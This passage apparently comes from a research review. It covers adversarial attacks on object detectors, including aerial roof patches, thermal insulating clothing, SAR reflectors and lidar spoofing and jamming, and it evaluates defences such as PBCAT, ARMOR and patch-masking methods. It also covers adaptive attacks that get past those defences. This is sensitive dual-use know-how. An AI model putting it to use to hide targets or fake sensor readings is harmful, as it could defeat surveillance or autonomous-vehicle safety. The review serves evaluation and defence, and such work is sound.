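In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to hide aircraft from YOLOv2 in satellite and aerial pictures. The team, which included Dutch defence ministry staff, digitally added computed patches to the pictures and compared them with control patches of random noise. They treated the detector's results on the unaltered pictures as correct, so the average precision without a patch is 100% by definition.

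| Position and size of the patch | Average precision, computed patch (%) | Average precision, noise patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 4% of its box | 5.6 | 52.3 |
| On the aircraft, 1% of its box | 37.8 | 94.0 |
| Beside the aircraft, same size as the larger patch | 83.3 | 99.0 |

The larger patch caused the biggest drop, but random noise of the same size removed 48 points, about half of that drop. The smaller patch is better evidence that the computed pattern matters, because noise accounted for only 6 points of its 62-point drop. A less colourful version of the small patch was much less effective.

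Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch on an aircraft to have a similar effect, but they did not test one. Such expectations can be wrong: in the 2022 trial, a patch on the roof of a Jeep never worked as intended.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches by putting A0 posters on the roofs of three cars and filming the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In other runs, they laid printed strips on the ground around a car. The detector was a version of YOLOv3 they had retrained on overhead pictures. To measure the effect, they divided the average objectness score with the patch by the average without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means the average score fell by three-quarters.

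In the street below the building, the roof patches gave ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, a drop of 66% to 80%. In the car park under the drone, the ratios for the three cars were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. The strips were less effective than the roof patches in the physical test, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748, although they had been more effective in the digital test.

Du and colleagues do not describe testing a printed random patch, so their physical results lack a control. In their digital tests, a random roof patch cut the objectness score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Two of the three physical results from the car park, drops of 49% and 25%, are therefore no larger than a random patch might have produced. The physical drops in the street are well above the 29% from the random patch. A lower score also does not always mean a missed car. A 40% drop takes a score of 0.98 to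 0.59, which still passes a threshold of 0.5.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) does not independently confirm these findings, because it presents the same physical experiment on three cars. Woo and Lee credit Du and colleagues in their table of physical results, which contains the same values, and their totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames are the sums of the earlier study's frame counts.

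Woo and Lee's new evidence comes from digital tests, in which they pasted patches onto cars in street pictures and measured mAP and the average drop in objectness. While optimising one set of patches, they also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness.

| Patch on the roof | mAP (%) | Average drop in objectness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Random | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Computed, no simulated weather | 6.0 | 72.6 |
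| Computed, with simulated weather | 4.1 | 53.8 |

The random patch alone lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed patch without simulated weather. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but covering the car seems to explain about 70% of the roof patch's effect. The pattern mattered more when the patches lay on the ground on either side of the car, where random strips lowered mAP to 39.7% and computed strips lowered it to 10.9%.

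The two measures also give conflicting results on simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that simulating weather while computing a patch does not help the attacker. But mAP was lower for patches computed this way in all six of their comparisons, which covered three patch layouts, each tested with and without weather in the pictures. One possible reason is that mAP also falls when false boxes outrank real cars, whereas the objectness measure covers only the real cars. The study does not count false boxes, so this is a guess.

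Smoothing mattered much more in Woo and Lee's tests than in Yuan and Zhang's. The strips around the car lowered objectness by an average of 33% without a smoothness penalty, about 80% with a moderate one and 47% with a very strong one. Cars are small in these pictures, so fine texture may not help the attacker much, while a very strong penalty leaves the strip with almost no pattern.

In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put four squares of plain colour, without texture, on each aircraft. They choose the colours and positions by repeatedly querying the detector, without access to its inner workings. In digital tests on three detectors, the squares hid 71% to 95% of the aircraft, compared with 3% to 11% for noise patches. The researchers then stuck coloured paper on four alloy model aircraft, and YOLOv5 missed all four in photographs taken from a fixed position and angle.

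Plain blocks of colour should be less affected by distance than fine patterns, but this physical test could not show that because the camera never moved. Four successes are also weak evidence of a high success rate, because an attack that works half the time would succeed on all four models in about 6% of such tests.

Roof patches are now common enough that *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test a defence for aerial detectors. Of these aerial attacks, only the Jeep patches were meant to create false detections, and they failed.

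### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so it works in complete darkness. Its image has one brightness value per pixel and no colour. The brightness depends on the temperature of the surface and on its emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it emits at that temperature. A surface with low emissivity emits less of its own radiation and reflects more from its surroundings. The total power leaving each square metre is

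M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where ε is the emissivity, T the temperature of the surface, Tₛ the temperature of the surroundings (both in kelvin) and σ a physical constant. Suppose a jacket has a surface temperature of 30 °C and the surroundings are at 20 °C. With an emissivity of 0.95, the jacket looks as warm as an ideal emitter at 29.5 °C. With an emissivity of 0.63, it looks as if it were at 26.4 °C, about 3 degrees cooler, although its real temperature has not changed. If the surroundings were also at 30 °C, the two surfaces would look the same.

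The estimate is close to a real measurement, even though the formula covers all wavelengths and the camera records only some of them. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel whose emissivity they could change electrically by 0.32, and measured differences of 2 to 3 °C between its light and dark areas.

Attackers can also change the surface temperature. Early studies used light bulbs or heating films. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that these need a power supply and careful control. Many later studies used insulating material, which appears as a dark area in thermal images because it keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface.

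*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled test of insulation. The researchers optimised the layout of insulating patches inside clothing, using a 3D model of a person seen from all sides. Volunteers then wore this clothing, a version with randomly placed patches, or ordinary clothes, and turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv9 missed.

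| Clothing | Missed indoors (%) | Missed outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Random layout | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Computed layout | 80.1 | 76.9 |

The layout accounts for about 54 percentage points of the misses, much more than the material alone. These results depend on the confidence threshold, which was 0.7. In simulation, the clothing worked less well at lower thresholds, although the computed layout still worked much better than the random one. An operator could therefore find more of the wearers by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

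The clothing's effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. When standing volunteers crossed their arms over part of the pattern, the success rate fell from 81% to 61%. Zhu and colleagues also expect the clothing to work poorly above about 30 °C, when the insulated areas are nearly as warm as the rest of the body.

The background can matter as much as the patch's pattern. Chen and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology made fixed patches for people to wear and tested them in different surroundings, mainly at 2 to 8 metres. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

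| Pattern | Indoors (%) | Field with vegetation (%) | City (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.5 | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Computed for fields | 93.3 | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Computed for cities | 93.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |

A pattern designed for fields lost two-thirds of its effect in a city, which is why the electrically controlled panel can switch patterns when the wearer moves. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the rates above 90% came from fixed patches. Even with the right pattern, the panel reached only 82.4% in fields and 56.3% in cities.

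Thermal attacks are hard to rank by success rate. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier studies for evaluating them inconsistently. The short test distances are a bigger problem for military use. On a 640-pixel-wide thermal camera with a 49-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide spans 44 pixels across at 8 metres but only 3 or 4 at 100 metres.

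All of these thermal attacks are meant to make the detector miss people. A warm dummy with a human outline could in principle cause a false detection, because it would look much like a person in a thermal image, but it would be a decoy and would not need a computed pattern.

### Synthetic-aperture radar

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it receives along the way into one image, with as much detail as a much larger antenna would give. It works at night and through cloud, and its use is growing. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies ICEYE and Capella Space had 48 and 7 radar satellites, respectively, in June 2025.

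People find these images hard to interpret, so users rely heavily on software and an attacker has less need to make a change look natural, but producing the change at all is difficult.

A dark sticker darkens the pixels it covers in a photograph, but a radar pixel combines echoes that can reinforce or cancel each other. Two equally strong echoes in the same pixel produce a signal four times as intense as one echo alone if their waves are in step, and no signal if they are exactly out of step. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving one of the reflectors 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar is enough to switch between the two, because it shortens the round trip by half a wavelength. The strength of an echo also changes with the radar's viewing angle.

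Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, write the image that a real attack would produce as

x′ = I(sᵣ + sⱼ)

where sᵣ is the signal from the scene, sⱼ is the signal that the attacker adds and I is the process that turns signals into an image. The attacker controls only sⱼ. A digital attack changes the pixels of x′ directly, and there may be no reflector or transmitter that could produce the result.

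According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR recognition by late 2025. Many papers call their attacks "physical", but all the evaluations were simulations. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese review, calls such methods pseudo-physical because they account for how objects scatter radar waves but still alter a finished image.

*SAIPAS* uses a more realistic simulation. It models metal corner reflectors, which send a strong echo back towards the radar, and processes the simulated signals into a radar image. Earlier methods assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would look from and could point the reflectors that way. Without that assumption, Lemeire and colleagues still fooled a target classifier in 69.1% of cases with four reflectors. Their attack required knowledge of the classifier. It also caused wrong labels, so the result doesn't show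 how often reflectors would cause false detections in an otherwise empty area.

Zhang and colleagues computed patches that darken parts of ships in radar images and tested them on 100 images with a version of YOLOv5. The patches raised the share of ships missed from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false positives from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. An older patch method, which replaces pixels instead of darkening them, produced 0.668 false positives per image.

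This attack clearly causes both kinds of error at once. The patches lay on the ships, so some of the false boxes may have been badly placed detections of those ships, which would mislead an operator less than a false ship in open water. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of false box or test a random patch as a control. They suggest that a jamming transmitter could produce the same darkening, but they tested only altered images.

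### Laser scanners

A laser scanner, also called lidar, sends out short pulses of light and times the echoes. The distance to an object is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. By repeating this in many directions, the scanner builds up a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. A detector then looks for groups of points shaped like vehicles or people. A flat printed pattern barely changes these distances, but an unusual shape or a material that absorbs the light can.

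An attacker can also send light to the scanner. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* describes the common strategy, in which the attacker picks up the scanner's pulses and returns fake ones after a delay. If the scanner registers a fake pulse as an echo that took 100 nanoseconds, it records a point 15 metres away, even if nothing is there. Enough such points in the right places can make the detector report a "ghost" object.

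The number of points needed to fake an object depends on its distance. A scanner that measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically gets about 1,100 points from the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 10 metres, but only about 40 at 50 metres. A detector must therefore accept quite sparse groups of points to find distant cars. According to *ATLAS* (2026), which simulates laser attacks to test detectors, earlier researchers injected thousands of points per frame, enough to form object-like shapes.

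*MOBA* (2025) traces ghost objects to 2019 work by Cao and colleagues, who synchronised their equipment with the scanner. Wang and colleagues, in a summary of physical attacks on driving systems, also list Sun and colleagues (2020) and Jin and colleagues (2023) among those who created false objects by injecting laser signals. Jin's group also hid real objects. Creating false objects is thus an established line of research for laser scanners, unlike for aerial and thermal cameras.

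The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights, because the attack changes the measurement before the detector receives it. *ATLAS* assumes only that the attacker knows the scanner's published scan pattern. But the attacker needs precisely synchronised equipment nearby, with a clear line of sight to the scanner. This is harder to arrange than putting up a poster by a road, especially if the target is moving.

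Injected light can also overwhelm the scanner. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that send pulses at a much higher rate than the scanner, so that nearly every measurement picks up several false returns. The point cloud becomes almost random, and the danger is that the detector can miss pedestrians.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) reports that researchers regard hiding real objects as more dangerous than adding false ones, since a car that misses a real obstacle is more likely to cause a fatal collision. That ranking is for driving, and a surveillance operator who has to check every detection might care more about false objects.

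### When does a second sensor remove a false object?

A second sensor can expose a false detection if it would have responded to a real object and does not. Suppose a colour camera reports a person and there is a 60% chance that the person is real, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A thermal camera pointed at the same place detects nobody. If the two sensors make errors independently, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(no thermal detection if a person is there) / P(no thermal detection if nobody is there)

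The table assumes that the thermal detector correctly reports nobody in 95% of empty places.

| Situation | Chance that it misses a real person (%) | Chance that the person is real, after the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 10 | 14 |
| Person in clothing that usually defeats the detector | 80 | 56 |
| Person almost beyond the camera's range | 90 | 59 |

In good conditions, the missing thermal detection nearly rules out a person. In the other two cases, it is very weak evidence, because the thermal camera would probably have missed a real person too. A successful hiding attack on one sensor can therefore also make it harder to reject false detections from another.

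The second sensor needs to measure something the attacker has not imitated. A poster lying flat on the road may look like a vehicle to a camera, but a laser scanner should measure a flat road. A full-size model of a vehicle would have the right shape for both sensors. If it also had a heat source, a thermal camera might confirm the false detection instead of correcting it.

The same reasoning applies to hidden objects. Zhu and colleagues' insulating clothing looks ordinary to a colour camera, so a visible-light detector should still find the wearer in daylight, though not in the dark. Attackers have begun to address this with patches designed to mislead visible and thermal cameras together, several of which Chen and colleagues cite.

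How a system combines its sensors matters as much as which sensors it uses. Suppose each of two detectors finds 90% of real objects and produces 0.1 false positives per image, and that the second detector confirms 5% of the first one's false positives by chance. If the system requires a detection from both, false positives fall to 0.005 per image, but it finds only 81% of real objects. If it accepts a detection from either one, it finds 99%, but false positives rise to almost 0.2 per image.

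If a system requires both sensors to agree, an attacker can hide an object by hiding it from one of them, and if it accepts a report from either, fooling one sensor creates a false object. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the second rule explains why a Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian despite its radar and ultrasonic sensors. Many modern systems merge the data inside a single neural network, which makes it harder to predict how much weight a contradiction between the sensors will get.

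Some sensors are useful as a check because outside signals can't easily reach them. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected laser points to mislead a vehicle about its position. They could detect the attack with an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, because its measurements did not match the movement implied by the laser data. The same sensor would be little help against a ghost vehicle on the road ahead, since it measures only the motion of the vehicle that carries it.

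## Do attacks work on detectors the attacker has not seen, and do defences hold?

Injecting false laser points requires no knowledge of the detector, but a printed pattern has to be computed on a particular model. Outside a laboratory, attackers rarely have the weights of the model they want to fool, so their success depends on whether a pattern computed on a substitute model also fools the target.

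### Why some patterns transfer and others don't

Most detectors have a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into boxes. Developers often start from one of a few backbones trained on ImageNet, then train the whole detector on COCO. Models with this much in common tend to respond to the same faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues found for classifiers.

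The heads have less in common. YOLOv3 gives every candidate box an objectness score and DETR does not, so a pattern computed only to lower objectness has no direct target in DETR. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because each of their features draws on a smaller part of the image, so a local change disturbs fewer of them.

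The earlier linear example, in which a change of 2/255 per input raised the score by 1.18, gives a rough idea of how similar two models must be for an attack to transfer. If a second model has weights of the same size, but only a share s of them have the same sign as in the first, the same change raises its score by (2s − 1) × 1.18. If half the signs agree, the score does not change. If 60% agree, it rises by 0.24, which lifts a background box's confidence from 0.20 to 0.24. About 73% would have to agree for the box to reach a threshold of 0.30.

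Attackers can improve their chances by computing one pattern on several models at once. They minimise

L = Σₘ αₘ · Lₘ

where Lₘ is the attack loss on model m and αₘ is that model's weight in the sum. As with averaging over many views, this favours changes that work in every case, which here means weaknesses that the models share.

### Success on unseen models

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach to make AdvAD, a patch that hides objects. They computed it on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and also computed versions on the other two pairs from a set of three detectors. The table gives the mAP that remained when they pasted each patch onto objects in COCO images. An asterisk marks the detector they had not used to compute that patch.

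| Patch | YOLOv5 (%) | Faster R-CNN (%) | SSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1* |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9* | 21.0 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2* | 28.3 | 29.0 |

The computed patches removed 12 to 26 points more than a white patch did on the unseen detector, and 16 to 31 points more on the detectors used to compute them. The patches therefore lost some of their effect on the unseen detector but kept much of it. However, the patch computed without YOLOv5 was more effective against YOLOv5 than one of the two patches computed with it.

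Zhu and colleagues emphasise adjusting the weights αₘ during optimisation, but leaving this out changed mAP by at most 0.4 points. An older patch, computed on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD at 37.5%, so the gain on this unseen model was about 5 points. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patch, but they give only example pictures, not success rates.

A patch computed on a single model can also transfer well in digital tests. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, computed patches to hide people from eight detectors, seven of them YOLO models, and tried every patch on every detector. They treated the detectors' results on unaltered images as correct, so mAP without a patch is 100%. With a patch, mAP on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, averages 10.4% when the patch was computed on the detector being tested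 and 16.4% when it was computed on a different one. On COCO, the averages are 3.8% and 10.5%.

These figures lack a control with a blank patch, and Yan and colleagues tested printed patches only at distances up to 1.5 metres. Their results still show that a recent detector can be vulnerable, since a patch computed on YOLOv9 cut that detector's mAP on INRIA to 7.0%.

Transfer was much weaker in aerial images. Wang and colleagues, who developed the ARMOR defence, used YOLOv3 to compute a roof patch. The patch lowered the average confidence in cars from 0.96 to 0.36 on a version of YOLOv3 that they had trained further on local images, but only from 0.66 to 0.55 on YOLOv11n, a much smaller model.

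### Forty-eight detectors in a simulator

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of old patterns on other detectors. They put 23 published physical attacks into a driving simulator and ran 48 detectors on the resulting images, for more than 8,000 evaluations. In the main tests, each attack appeared in 7,200 images covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera directions. Because every attack appeared under the same conditions, the comparison is fairer than one between separate outdoor trials.

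Lian and colleagues define the success rate as the relative fall in recall. If a detector finds 80% of vehicles without the attack and 60% with it, the success rate is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 25%. Some vehicle patterns had success rates above 70%, while others never reached 20%. Most attacks on person detection stayed below 20%, and a few had negative rates, meaning that the detector found more people with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that a garish pattern can make its wearer easier to detect.

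The detectors also differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks, and most attacks failed on the YOLO series, RTMDet and a version of RetinaNet with an EfficientNet backbone. All 48 models were trained on COCO and about two-thirds used the same type of backbone, ResNet-50, so shared data and architecture don't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

These low rates are hard to interpret because many of the patterns were older than the detectors and the conditions were difficult for any attack. An attacker who computed a new pattern on a newer model might do better. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, darkness and long distances, several attacks on YOLOv7 became more effective. Yan and colleagues tested their pasted patches without any of these difficulties, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

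Nguyen and colleagues, whose evaluation includes detectors pretrained on images and text together, list the need for stronger attacks on modern detectors as a gap for future research. This fits the pattern in the simulator and suggests that current attacks are weak, but it is also a reason to expect better ones.

None of these figures measures false detections. Lian and colleagues chose recall, which does not count false boxes, because they define an error as a missed object.

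In the one small test of transfer for a creation attack, the patch worked less well on later YOLO models and barely at all on the detectors whose designs differed most. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) mainly compare defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, but their supplement includes a patch computed to make YOLOv2 report a person. They pasted it into photographs without people and measured the average precision for "person", presumably treating each patch as the person to be found, so a high score means a successful attack. The patch scored 35.4 on YOLOv2, 23.4 on YOLOv3 and 12.9 on YOLOv4, but only 3.0 on SSD and 1.8 on Mask R-CNN.

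This result is better evidence about transfer than the APRICOT photographs. In those, detectors responded to patches made for other detectors nearly as often as to their own, but they may have been reacting to any coloured card. That explanation is less plausible here because a plain card is unlikely to look like a person. However, the result comes from a single patch, and the newest of the six detectors dates from 2020.

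### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, also works to some extent for detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to patches and patterned clothing. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the gradient is largest, since changes there affect the loss most. It changes pixel values in those squares by up to 64/255 of their range, and across the whole image by up to 4/255, then trains the network on the result.

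The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people. In each case, the attacker computed the pattern with full knowledge of the defence. The clothing results come from rendered 3D figures.

| Defence | No attack, INRIA | Patch | Clothing (AdvTexture) | Clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ten defences without adversarial training | 69.1–96.8 | 19.3–64.4 | 0.0–6.0 | 0.2–5.8 |
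| Adversarial training, faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point, a much smaller loss than in robust ImageNet classifiers. Training with patches alone gave a score of 35.4 under the patch attack, no better than ordinary training. Adding faint changes to the whole image raised this to 72.8. Selecting the most sensitive squares then made the largest difference against clothing attacks.

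The protection varies between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage model, PBCAT raised average precision under the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0. On the transformer DN-DETR, average precision against AdvTexture reached just 16.8 with PBCAT. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models because the method needs a backbone that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics cards.

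Attackers without access to the defended model did much worse. Two patches computed on the ordinary Faster R-CNN left PBCAT's version with scores of 90.9 and 86.3. A defence can therefore look almost perfect in a transfer test and still lose a fifth of its score when the attacker has the weights.

### Finding the patch and covering it

Many defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the patch from the image before detection. They search for suspicious-looking areas and paint over them, usually in black or grey. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 detectors. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, averaged over the detectors.

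| Defence | What it looks for | No patch | Hiding patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on natural-looking ones | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 |
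| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 92.7 | 63.1 |
| SAC | Patches, using a network that outlines them | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| Jedi | Dense, unpredictable detail | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 91.0 | 56.7 |
| DIFFender | Areas that an image generator would restore differently | 86.6 | 56.2 |

Every defence recovered a large part of the lost accuracy, but some had serious drawbacks. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet and LGS sometimes mistake ordinary background for a patch and cover it, which helps explain why they lose accuracy on clean images.

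Defences that learn what patches look like can fail badly on a new kind of patch. With SAC in place, average precision under one clothing pattern was only 4.2. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a larger collection of patches that did not include this pattern, the score rose to 71.3. The same retraining raised Adyolo's score on the pattern only from 18.3 to 22.4.

Patches that resemble a dog or another ordinary picture are harder to find but weaker. Without a defence, two such patches left average precision at 73.5 and 71.2, compared with 34 to 44 for three patches with conspicuous abstract patterns.

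Zheng and colleagues also tested the defences on printed patches. They printed 30 and took 540 photographs of them with a phone, at 3, 6 and 9 metres and with different angles and light levels. The attacks weakened with distance. Without any defence, average precision rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with scores 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

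Most defences that had done well digitally also did well in the photographs, but PAD did not. It found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and covered them too, which hid them from the detector. The test averaged 18 photographs per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of exact success rates.

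### Attacks computed with the defence in view

Most of these tests used patches from attackers who did not know about the defence. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. Against a defence that outlines patches, for example, the attacker can minimise

L = L_hide + λ · A

where L_hide is the usual hiding loss, A is the area that the defence marks as suspicious and λ sets how much that area counts. The result is a patch that misleads the detector and escapes the search. Against LGS, which looks for abrupt pixel changes, the attacker makes the patch smoother.

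The original papers on SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet had tested them against adaptive attacks. In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues describe repeating those attacks and designing new ones for the other four defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and smooth patches got past LGS. Zmask and Jedi were harder to bypass, because a patch without strong activity or dense detail also affects the detector less. DIFFender's random steps made it harder to attack than NutNet.

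PAD was the least affected, but this may be because the attack on it was weaker, and a better attack might succeed. Zheng and colleagues could not calculate gradients through the large segmentation model that PAD relies on, so they used the less direct method of making the patch blend in with its surroundings.

In tests by Li and colleagues, how well a defence worked also depended heavily on the type of attack. Of their ten defences without adversarial training, Jedi did best against an adaptive patch, scoring 64.4, but it scored only 2.3 and 0.7 against adaptive clothing. A defence that looks for a small suspicious area is poorly suited to a pattern that covers most of the person.

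### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences prove that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a given image. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered. If one copy covers the attacker's whole patch and leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find the object there, whatever the patch's pattern. The proof holds only under assumptions about the patches, such as their number and size.

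Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker and another certified method, DetectorGuard, against one or two patches per scene. With one patch, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet, which offers no guarantee. This comparison is a little unfair to the certified methods, which are meant to limit the damage from the worst possible patch. But ObjectSeeker's guarantee also requires computing time that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

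ObjectSeeker claims protection only against patches that hide objects, not against patches that create false ones. It accepts objects that it finds in partly covered copies of the image, and a patch that imitates a person remains visible in many of those copies, so the detector can still report a person.

### A defence for small aerial collections

Adversarial training usually needs a large set of labelled pictures, but a team that sets up a new aerial camera may have only a few hundred. Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR for this situation and trained it on 780 images of a street. It has three phases:

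- ordinary training on the local images;
- training on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels;
- training on a mixture of these blacked-out images and the originals.

The blacked-out images train the network to rely on the car itself, and the random patches train it to detect a car even when its roof is covered. Neither step requires a computed attack or extra labels. The table shows YOLOv3's average confidence for real cars.

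| Images | Model before local training | Ordinary local training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch computed on the original model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Patch computed with the defence in view | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

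ARMOR clearly helps against these patches, but the detector's confidence still averaged only 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the cars would fall below a detection threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues later found an adaptive attack that lowered the confidence to 0.48.

Motion blur weakens ARMOR's detection of cars even when there is no patch, a problem that did not appear on the clean street images. On moving toy cars without a patch, its confidence was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.27. The same calculation suggests that it would miss about 29% of these cars, while the model with ordinary training would miss almost none. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur affects ARMOR more because it relies so heavily on the car's appearance. They used toys because driving fast in the test area would have been dangerous, so it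 is uncertain how much blur would weaken detection in real traffic.

### Can a defence add false alarms?

ARMOR caused false positives during its development. After the second phase, average precision on unaltered images was 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the same training without blacked-out images. In the blacked-out images, the parts that were not black always showed cars, so the network reported many cars in ordinary background. Adding the original images in the third phase brought the score back to 1.00. Wang and colleagues would have missed this problem if they had measured only the confidence given to real cars.

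They tested ARMOR only against hiding attacks, as Li and colleagues did with PBCAT. The supplement reports results for the patch that imitates a person against the nine defences that cover patches. Higher numbers again mean more successful false detections. The researchers computed the patch on YOLOv2.

| Defence | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 23.4 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
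| NutNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NAPGuard | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| LGS | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Zmask | 6.5 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| DIFFender | 6.7 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| SAC | 18.2 | 24.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Jedi | 19.3 | 11.3 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Adyolo | 35.1 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 4.7 |

In Zheng and colleagues' tests on SSD, five of the nine defences increased the score, and Zmask and DIFFender roughly quadrupled it. This may be because a defence that covers only part of a patch can leave a shape that looks more like a person than the whole patch did. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only Adyolo made matters worse, because it recognised the patch as a person instead of as a patch.

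Encouragingly, the four defences that did best here were also the best against hiding patches. However, the researchers computed this patch without accounting for any defence, so the zeros for NutNet and PAD don't show how either defence would perform against an adaptive creation attack.

The scores also count only false detections of people, so they leave out errors like those in the APRICOT photographs, where detectors often reported PAD's black shapes as other objects. An operator who watches for people would not notice those errors, but one who has to check every box would.

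## How often do military recognition systems raise false alarms?

Targets are usually rare in a search over a large area. An operator who has to check every box the detector draws may then find that nearly all are false, even if the detector rarely makes a mistake.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an armed force photographs 10,000 square kilometres from the air and divides the images into 1,000,000 tiles, each covering 100 by 100 metres. Of these tiles, 100 contain a missile launcher. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly reports a launcher in 0.1% of the empty tiles. That gives 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones (999,900 × 0.001), so about 8% of the alarms are correct.

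The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of tiles that hold a target, r is the recall and f is the share of empty tiles that cause a false alarm. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to be about 0.009%, or 9 empty tiles in 100,000. A rate of 0.1 false positives per image, which is reasonable for a pedestrian detector, would produce about 100,000 false alarms if each tile counted as one image.

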